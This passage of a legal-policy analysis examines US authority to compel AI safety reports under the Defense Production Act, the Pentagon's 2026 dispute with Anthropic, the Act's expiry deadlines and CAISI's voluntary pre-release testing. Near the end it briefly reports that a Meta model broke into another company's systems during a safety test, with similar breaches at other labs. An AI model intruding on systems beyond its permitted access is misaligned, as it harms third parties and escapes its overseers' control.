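The political part is stronger, because AI regulation is controversial and many people expect the technology to transform the economy. Much would depend on whether a judge saw the proposed rule as an industry survey, which is routine and which Congress had expressly authorized, or as supervision of frontier AI safety, which would be a new and important role for BIS to claim under a general investigative power. The first description seems more accurate, because the rule required only reports and didn't let BIS approve or block a model. BIS would have had a much harder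 time using section 705 to require licenses.

### What the 2026 tariff ruling adds

Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President "regulate" imports, among other things, during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law doesn't authorize tariffs.

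Rozenshtein sees the ruling as a warning to officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. He says the Court used the major questions doctrine to strike down the tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it: Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The decision therefore doesn't give companies a new majority opinion on the doctrine to cite, although *West Virginia v. EPA* is still binding precedent.

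The ruling has mixed implications for a future reporting requirement. It weakens the argument that courts should apply the doctrine less strictly to emergency statutes, since Roberts refused to exempt them. Mehra suggested in 2025 that an AI order about foreign threats would be safer from the doctrine because the President has independent powers over foreign affairs. Roberts rejected a similar argument for tariffs, partly because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, so they might be sympathetic to Mehra's suggestion, but a demand for test results from American companies is mostly a domestic matter.

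BIS also has a stronger textual argument under section 705 than Trump had under IEEPA. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs or taxes, so his lawyers had to argue that the power to "regulate" included the power to impose tariffs. Section 705 expressly mentions information, reports and records. A company challenging the AI reporting requirement would therefore have to argue that BIS was using an express power for the wrong purpose, which is usually harder than showing that a power doesn't exist.

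### Compelled speech

Even if the DPA authorizes the reports, a company could argue that requiring them violates the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to compel speech. This argument would be much stronger against a rule that forced companies to publish their results.

Two Supreme Court cases set the main limits on forced statements to the public. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. States can require such statements if they are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, tell clients about state-funded abortions. The notice was about services the centers didn't provide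 and a highly controversial subject.

Under these cases, the government could more easily make an AI company publish a test score than a statement that its model threatens the nation. BIS would have had companies report to officials in confidence, as businesses do when they file tax returns, without having to publish either one or deliver the government's message to anyone.

Confidentiality doesn't fully remove the First Amendment problem. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately give the state the names of their major donors, because it could discourage people from supporting unpopular causes. One of the charities that won the case, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, later opposed the BIS rule. In August 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess, and report confidentially, whether their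 services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought this compelled the businesses to give opinions on a controversial subject.

Red-team results don't reveal anybody's political associations, so the donor case is only a distant comparison. The second case is closer. BIS would face fairly low legal risk if it asked how many working exploits a model wrote in a test. The risk would be higher if it asked a company for its opinion on how dangerous its model was to society, and the catch-all question about national security risks could have invited such opinions.

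### Demands for records and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses against unreasonable searches, but it gives them little protection against a well-drafted demand for records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier ruling. Under that decision, an agency can demand information if it has authority to conduct the inquiry, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant.

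BIS's questions about red-team tests on four dangers were probably specific enough. The catch-all was more open to challenge, depending on what BIS asked under it. A company would also have to show that BIS lacked authority or wanted irrelevant information, and that argument would mostly repeat the dispute over the DPA's purpose.

The case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and objected when the agency wanted to disclose some of it and use it to evaluate competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for taking them. Whether Monsanto's data was protected in this way depended largely on the law in force when the company submitted it. For several years the statute had guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto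 could reasonably rely on that guarantee. After Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, the company could no longer expect secrecy for new submissions.

A confidential report to BIS would not normally destroy a trade secret, because competitors still wouldn't know it. If BIS later published a developer's training methods, the company could argue that section 705 had promised to protect them. The government could reply that the section warns companies about possible disclosure in the interest of national defense. The developer would be in a better position than Monsanto in one respect, because Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, whereas an AI company would get no such benefit from reporting to BIS. But the usual remedy for a taking is compensation afterwards, so this argument would probably not have allowed a company to withhold its report.

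## What can the government do if a report shows a dangerous model?

Section 705 lets the government collect information but gives it no power to delay, change or stop a model, and BIS's proposed rule would not have added that power. BIS could have taken a company to court for failing to report, but a company that reported a dangerous model on time and then released it would have complied with the rule. The government couldn't use Section 706 to block the release either, because that section authorizes injunctions only for violations of the DPA, and releasing a dangerous model is not a violation.

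Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives people with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company believes its filters will block nearly all requests for such help, and it plans to release the model in two weeks. Government scientists read the report and conclude that the filters are too weak.

Officials would probably start by calling the company. They might be able to warn it about a terrorist group it had never heard of, and few executives would want to launch a product after such a warning. Officials could also lift the report's confidentiality on national defense grounds and warn the public. If the company still insisted on releasing the model, officials would need a different legal power to stop it.

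### Other powers in the DPA

Title I lets the government put its own orders first, and it also contains an allocation power. The Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, according to CSET. In the hypothetical case, officials could try to use a priority order to get federal biologists immediate access to the model for testing, but the order would not affect what the company sold to everyone else.

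A very large order could delay the launch indirectly. If the company had set aside 50,000 chips for new customers and the Pentagon placed a priority order that needed 45,000 of them, the company might have to postpone. But the Pentagon would need a real use for all that computing, since a judge could easily recognize an order meant only to occupy the chips. This tactic also wouldn't work against a company that planned to publish the model's weights, because publishing them takes almost no computing.

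The allocation power is broader and lets the President distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Rozenshtein explains that the government used it during the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. In theory, a president could allocate all of a model's services to the government and none to the public.

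The DPA restricts this power, though. The President can't use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs. A finished model isn't scarce, because the company can copy it almost for free, and the government would be worried that too many people could get it. Government lawyers could argue that an online model is a service, so the limit on "material" doesn't apply. That argument is untested, and a judge would have to accept that Congress meant a law about defense supplies to let the President keep a product off the market.

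The DPA also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies cooperate for national defense with some protection from antitrust law. Several developers could use one to agree on safeguards or on holding back models with similar abilities. But a company that wants to release its model can decline to join. These agreements also take time to arrange, partly because the statute requires public notice and a review by the Attorney General. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took from May to August 2020 to set one up for pandemic medical supplies.

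### Export controls and emergency powers

BIS, which would have received the safety reports, also runs export controls under a separate statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can impose these controls quickly. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell its best AI chips to China. A similar letter might stop the developer from sending its model's weights abroad.

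The Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The rule used the same threshold as the reporting duty, 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Export controls don't cover sales to customers in the United States, where a terrorist could also use the model. They may not stop foreign customers from using it online either, because BIS has traditionally treated access to computing over the internet as a service rather than an export. The regulations also generally exclude software that anyone can download without restriction, so a developer might avoid them by publishing the weights, which is the hardest kind of release to undo.

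Under IEEPA, the emergency powers law, the President can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could do this in a day. If intelligence showed that a foreign group wanted the model, he could prohibit the company from dealing with that group or with customers in certain countries.

The government would find it much harder to use IEEPA to stop an American company from selling its own model to Americans. The law also protects trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges cited that protection in blocking Trump's restrictions on TikTok. An AI company could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. After the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, the government would also have trouble persuading judges to read IEEPA broadly.

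### Procurement and the Federal Trade Commission

The government could refuse to buy the model, which might persuade a company that depends on federal contracts to delay the release. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier from its sensitive computer systems as a "supply chain risk", but even then the company can still sell the model to the public. When the Pentagon gave Anthropic this designation in 2026, the Justice Department told a court that defense contractors could still use Anthropic's model for their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

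The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a better chance of getting a court order in time. It can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order against a company that is about to break the laws it enforces, including the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can also demand reports from companies. In September 2025, it asked seven companies how they tested chatbots that children might use as companions.

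The FTC would have its best case if the company had misled the public. If the company advertised the model as unable to help with biological weapons while its own tests showed it could, the FTC could call that deceptive. If the company was honest about the danger, the FTC would have to argue that the release was unfair because it was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The company could reply that most victims of a biological attack would never have been its customers.

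The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed in a settlement to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. That case was about broken privacy promises, and a settlement takes far longer than two weeks.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency had opened an industry-wide probe that covers leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A probe can lead to enforcement, but it doesn't itself stop a company from releasing a model.

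The government might be able to restrict who abroad could get the model, and it might win a court order if the company had lied. It has no general power to hold back a model for being dangerous, although some bills in Congress would let it shut systems down.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against an AI company because it wanted fewer restrictions on the company's model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail.

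Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. In July 2025, with the limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

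That fall, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He still gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

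Anthropic said it did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do in surveillance, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. According to AP, it said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, so it saw the dispute as one over who decides. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles might not have time for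 that call. The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic could train its own moral and policy judgments into a later version of Claude without telling anyone.

The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supported the government in court. It argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology can endanger operations even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but a weaker reason to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, since Anthropic would still train the model.

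### Could Title I remove a model's safeguards?

The Pentagon never issued a DPA order, so the public has not seen its full legal argument. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, which he calls an "enormous escalation" from the reporting power Biden used. He distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon might have made.

The Pentagon could have demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions. It would have argued that the model's weights and abilities stayed the same, so it was asking for an existing product on new terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the restrictions, which supports that argument. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions were part of its product and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

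The difference matters because Title I's regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply. It can also refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override either refusal, and the allocation power lets the President set conditions. Charlie Bullock, whose 2024 paper examined the reporting duty, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power may favor the government.

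The Pentagon could instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself, which looks more like ordering a new product. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But James Baker, the former judge who wrote CSET's paper on the DPA, thinks that if Congress wanted companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly.

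Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge refused because Congress had not given the government that power. The Pentagon would have had a stronger argument than the FBI, because the DPA expressly allows some compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on a general law about court orders. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if courts decide that training a model is a way for a company to express its values, which they have not yet settled.

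Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that either demand would be "without precedent" under the DPA. He said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. A lawyer named Turner, quoted in McCarter & English's *Can the Pentagon force an AI company to loosen its guardrails?*, also called the situation unprecedented and expected many lawsuits. The government's legal theory might still have been right, even without a precedent.

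### What the government did instead

On 26 February, a Pentagon spokesman repeated the ultimatum but mentioned only the supply chain designation and the end of the partnership. Amodei refused the same day, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March, he formally designated it under two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March.

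The California court considered the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In August, it ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The judge used the DPA threat as evidence against the government, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. She also noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

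The other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), was decided under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority decided that training Claude to follow restrictions could count as manipulating it, even without bad intentions.

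The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

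The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but does not ban Anthropic from the whole federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

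Neither court had to decide whether the DPA would have allowed Hegseth's demand. Another administration could make the same threat, and the threat might work without a court ruling on it.

### Would companies report less?

A full report under Biden's order would have described a model's safeguards and perhaps what the model could do without them. BIS would want this information to judge the danger, but the Pentagon might want it to learn what a less restricted model could offer the military.

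Suppose a report mentioned that a company kept an unfiltered version of its model for testing. If the company tried to reject a Title I order for that version, the Pentagon could cite it as proof that the product already existed. The company could reply that it doesn't supply test versions to customers. Confidentiality wouldn't necessarily keep the report from the Pentagon, because BIS shares survey information with other agencies. BIS would handle the reports and also administers the Title I system of priority orders, which can compel supply.

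The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives companies another reason to worry, because the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and a safety report would contain similar admissions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the 2018 law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer might have to choose between describing its safeguards frankly and protecting its defense contracts.

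The Anthropic dispute is only indirect evidence for this concern. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions because they were in its contract, and no mandatory reporting was in force at the time. A company can't legally ignore a section 705 demand just because it distrusts the government. But it could run fewer tests or describe its safeguards vaguely, and BIS's proposed rule would have left plenty of room for both.

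Some evidence suggests that the dispute discouraged people from speaking publicly. In the California case, 38 AI workers told the court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. After the D.C. Circuit ruling, *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that contractors might be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Confidential reports are different from public criticism, but a company that fears punishment for public criticism could reasonably be cautious in its reports too.

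The government could reduce this fear by promising not to use safety reports in procurement or Title I decisions. A later administration could withdraw that promise, so companies might not trust it unless it was in a statute.

The threat also put political support for the DPA at risk. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Section 705 also depends on that support whenever the Act comes up for renewal.

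## How long can a duty last that rests on an executive order and an expiring statute?

Biden's reporting duty could end if a president withdrew the order that created it or if Congress let section 705 expire. The order was withdrawn after 448 days. Most of the DPA, including section 705, then lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and in early December 2026 it was days away from expiring again.

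### The revocation

Hours after taking office on 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order revoking nearly eighty of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. He didn't need a notice period, public comments or a vote in Congress. The Secretary of Commerce no longer had instructions to require the reports, so companies no longer had to submit them.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that got in the way of the new policy. If that would take time, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The order doesn't mention the DPA or safety reports, but the White House complained at the time that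 Biden had burdened AI companies unnecessarily, so BIS had good reason to think its proposal was at risk.

BIS never finished the rule, and a proposed rule has no legal force, so there was nothing to repeal. The agency had taken more than ten months to write the proposal, so when the comment period ended, it had 101 days left to finish the rule before Trump's inauguration. On his first day, Trump also froze new regulations until his own appointees had reviewed them.

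Neither of Trump's orders mentions the companies' answers to the 2024 survey. Federal records law generally stops agencies from destroying records without the National Archives' approval, so BIS presumably still has them. The answers remain confidential because section 705 protects them, not Biden's order. They are probably of little use now, since they describe what companies were training or planning in early 2024.

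### Could the Commerce Department send another survey tomorrow?

The Secretary of Commerce could probably reimpose the reporting duty as long as section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force, because Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order left in place Obama's delegation of section 705 authority to the Secretary. The Secretary wouldn't need a new order from the President, although in practice no Secretary would do this against the President's wishes.

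BIS still surveys industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on barriers to additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, in defense production. An AI survey would go to far fewer companies.

BIS would first have to complete its usual checks. After Biden's 2023 order, it took 88 days to finish a questionnaire. It could start from that questionnaire, so a second survey might take only weeks to prepare. A company could still challenge the survey in court.

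A survey is weaker than the quarterly rule would have been, because companies don't have to tell BIS about training runs they plan after answering it. BIS could send a new questionnaire every quarter, but officials would have to choose to each time. If they lost interest, the reports would stop without any formal decision to end them.

The President can also move DPA powers between departments. In December 2026, the Interior Department issued its own rule on priority orders for energy. According to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026), the department adopted the Energy Department's regulations, revised to reflect changes in the President's delegations. That rule is unrelated to BIS's surveys, but a president could just as easily change the delegation so that a different agency questioned AI developers, or none did.

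So the law is a fairly small obstacle to a new survey while the DPA is in force. Trump's choice of voluntary testing is a larger one. A later president could reverse that choice on the first day in office, and that president's successor could restore it just as quickly.

### Would a finished rule have survived?

A finished rule would have lasted longer, though perhaps not much longer. BIS would have based it on section 705, so revoking Biden's order wouldn't have removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS would have had to repeal it.

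Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations issued under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, but requires at least 30 days of public comment and written responses to the comments. BIS would presumably have had to follow the same steps to repeal a rule. It would also have needed a good reason. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because the highway safety agency hadn't properly explained why it rejected airbags.

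However, someone has to bring such a case. The insurer State Farm could show that more crash injuries would cost it money. AI developers would have had no reason to sue over the end of a reporting duty, and a safety group would have had trouble showing that it was harmed by losing reports it was never going to see.

Trump's officials could also have made the rule ineffective without repealing it. Executive Order 14179 told agencies to use every available exemption, and BIS can already excuse companies from its surveys. The proposed rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so companies might have emailed their notices every quarter and never received any.

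Congress could have cancelled a finished rule even faster. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities in both chambers, with the President's signature. The agency then can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Any rule that BIS finished between October 2024 and Trump's inauguration would have been recent enough for the Republican Congress elected in 2024 to cancel, and that Congress cancelled more than a dozen of the Biden administration's rules this way. BIS's failure to finish the rule might therefore help a future president who wants to issue a similar one, because an unfinished proposal doesn't trigger that restriction.

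### Four expiry dates in fifteen months

Congress extended the DPA for five years in 2014, and its next extension, in the defense authorization law for fiscal 2019, ran for another six. The extensions since then have been much shorter.

| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Congress missed the date, and most of the Act lapsed |
| 30 January 2026 | A stopgap spending law revived the Act until this date |
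| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended the Act by eight months |
| 11 December 2026 | Another stopgap spending law added ten weeks |

The 2025 lapse ended on 12 November, when Trump signed the first of these stopgap laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The current expiration date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's one-sentence amendment.

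The Senate put its stopgap into H.R. 6500, which had started as a trade bill, so the debate appears in the Congressional Record as *AGOA Extension Act*, named after a law on trade with Africa. *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, from the trade association ASA, includes the DPA in its summary of what the bill extends. GovCon Wire gives the votes as 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, so the extension wasn't controversial.

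The Act's long record suggests that it will survive. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 53 reauthorizations between 1950 and 2025, and at least two lapses in the previous forty years. Congress revived the Act after both lapses. The earlier one ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the whole Gulf War with most of the Act expired.

Even a short lapse would disrupt a duty with fixed dates. If BIS's quarterly rule had been in force in 2025, one notice would have been due on 15 October, two weeks into the lapse. A company could have refused to send it because the statute behind it had expired, and BIS would have had to decide whether to pursue the missing notice a month later. If Congress let the statute expire in December 2026, the same problem would arise with the notice due on 15 January 2027.

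### What survives if the Act expires

Four sections of the DPA are exempt from the expiry clause:

- **Section 104**, which mainly says that the Act doesn't authorize wage and price controls.
- **Section 707**, which protects companies from liability when they comply with the Act.
- **Section 708**, on voluntary agreements between companies.
- **Section 721**, under which the government reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

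The expiry clause exempts some sections of Title VII, but not section 705. It isn't clear how this fits with section 705's own wording, which gives the power two more years. A company could argue that section 705 ends with the rest of Title VII. BIS could reply that this reading makes the two extra years meaningless.

Even if BIS won that argument, it might not be able to start a new AI survey. The information would have to help the government administer the DPA or study the industrial base, and with Titles I and III gone there would be much less to administer. The two years make most sense as time to investigate violations from before the Act expired. BIS could try to rely on its power to study industry, but a company would have good reason not to comply until BIS went to court.

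If section 705 expired, the information that companies had already supplied might also be less protected. The ban on disclosing it is part of that section, so it's uncertain whether an official who leaked a report after the expiry would be committing a crime under the DPA. The Trade Secrets Act, which has no expiry date, also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authorization. Companies would therefore keep some protection even if the DPA ban under which they had supplied the information no longer applied.

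### The DPA Modernization Act

On 25 February 2026 the Republican Warren Davidson, the Democrat Joyce Beatty and three colleagues introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would extend the expiring parts of the DPA until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by 13 August.

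The bill would renumber section 705 as section 305 and change it in several ways:

- The President could obtain information only if it was "necessary" to administering the Act. The bill deletes the words "or appropriate, in his discretion".
- For industry studies, the information would have to be "essential".
- The maximum fine would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, both for companies that refuse to answer and for officials who leak the answers.
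- The government couldn't use the section to obtain sensitive personal information.

The first two changes would make another AI reporting duty harder to defend. BIS could probably still show that it needed to know about training runs, computing clusters and security to study the industry, but it would have more trouble showing that biological red-team results were essential to such a study. It also could no longer rely on the word "appropriate", which has been its best basis for claiming discretion since *Loper Bright*.

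Another part of the bill, however, would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the Act's definition of national defense. An administration that wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen could cite that language, which would be more relevant than anything BIS quoted in 2024.

The higher fine would still be too small to deter a frontier developer. The ban on collecting personal information could slightly limit what BIS can ask for, because the bill defines such information broadly, to include anything whose disclosure could cause a person substantial "embarrassment" or "inconvenience". For example, BIS could ask how many employees have access to a model's weights, but might not be able to ask for their names or the results of their background checks.

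H.R. 7688 would also send every civil suit challenging an action under the DPA to the D.C. Circuit. Appeals courts normally work from a written record, so a company would have less opportunity to question officials about their motives than in a district court. The bill would also apply the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements to DPA regulations. Those requirements expressly cover repeals, so a future reporting rule would be somewhat harder to remove than the one BIS proposed.

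For Title I, the bill would also delete "or appropriate" and would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes such a declaration as a condition for using Title I's priority powers at all, but the bill's wording seems narrower. It puts the condition in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and limits such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. On that reading, the condition wouldn't apply to an ordinary priority order, and perhaps not to the kind of demand the Pentagon threatened to make of Anthropic. It would be easy to satisfy anyway, because the President declares national emergencies himself and dozens are usually in force at once.

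H.R. 7688 mentions artificial intelligence only once. The bill would create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies could help national defense, and the subcommittee would have to consider covering AI and robotics, among other fields. The bill does not mention model safety, red-team testing or reports from AI developers. If Congress passed it in this form, BIS's power to ask questions would last longer but be subject to a stricter test, and it would be no clearer whether that power covers AI safety.

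### The December deadline

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not extended the DPA past 11 December, when the current spending law also expires. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* called another stopgap spending law apparently inevitable, and reported that the White House had suggested one that could run through 31 March. The last two stopgaps at the end of a funding period also extended the DPA, so the next one may well do the same, but that would add only a few months.

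The annual defense authorization bill could carry a longer renewal, as the fiscal 2019 bill did. An amendment to the fiscal 2027 bill, filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026), had the same Title I wording as H.R. 7688. The committee decides which amendments the House can debate, so filing one doesn't put it in the bill. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

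The Senate version has stalled. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* explains that the Armed Services Committee approved it 18–9 in June, but a July vote to open debate failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed. Legal 500 expected the two chambers to negotiate informally instead. Congress has passed a defense authorization bill 65 years in a row, so the negotiators have a strong reason to finish. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes them as still divided in mid-November over total defense spending and the conflict with Iran.

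Lawmakers also have little time. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take over on 3 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of H.R. 7688 would have to reintroduce it, and its 41–0 committee vote would no longer count. Democrats would also control the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the DPA. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, had objected to the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic.

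## Do voluntary testing agreements give the government the same information?

Voluntary agreements don't give the government the same information. They let its testers try some models themselves before release, whereas BIS would only have read companies' reports on their own tests. But the testers see only what a company agrees to share. As far as outsiders can tell, the agreements also leave out much of what BIS wanted to know about planned training runs, computing clusters and the security of model weights.

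### The CAISI agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The companies promised it access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the press release, describes what the government gets:

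- CAISI can test models before the public has them, and again afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.
- Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

CAISI said in a press release that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Versions without safeguards are especially valuable, but CAISI said only that developers "frequently" provide them, which implies that some developers sometimes hold them back, and it didn't say which ones.

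Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which overlap with the dangers Biden's order named. It also claims that every major US frontier lab now takes part, but Meta was not among the five companies. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Fortune (2026) described Meta as the third major lab to report such a breach, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

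The public has learned little from this testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency. CAISI published some reports on how safely particular systems performed but then stopped, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. CNN reported that the White House had told CAISI to delete its May announcement and stop communicating with the public, and had barred it from interagency meetings.

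Part of the trouble is that administration officials disagree about who should do the testing. Some want to route it through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and protecting government networks. Others told CNN that only CAISI has the right staff. Much of the industry also prefers CAISI.

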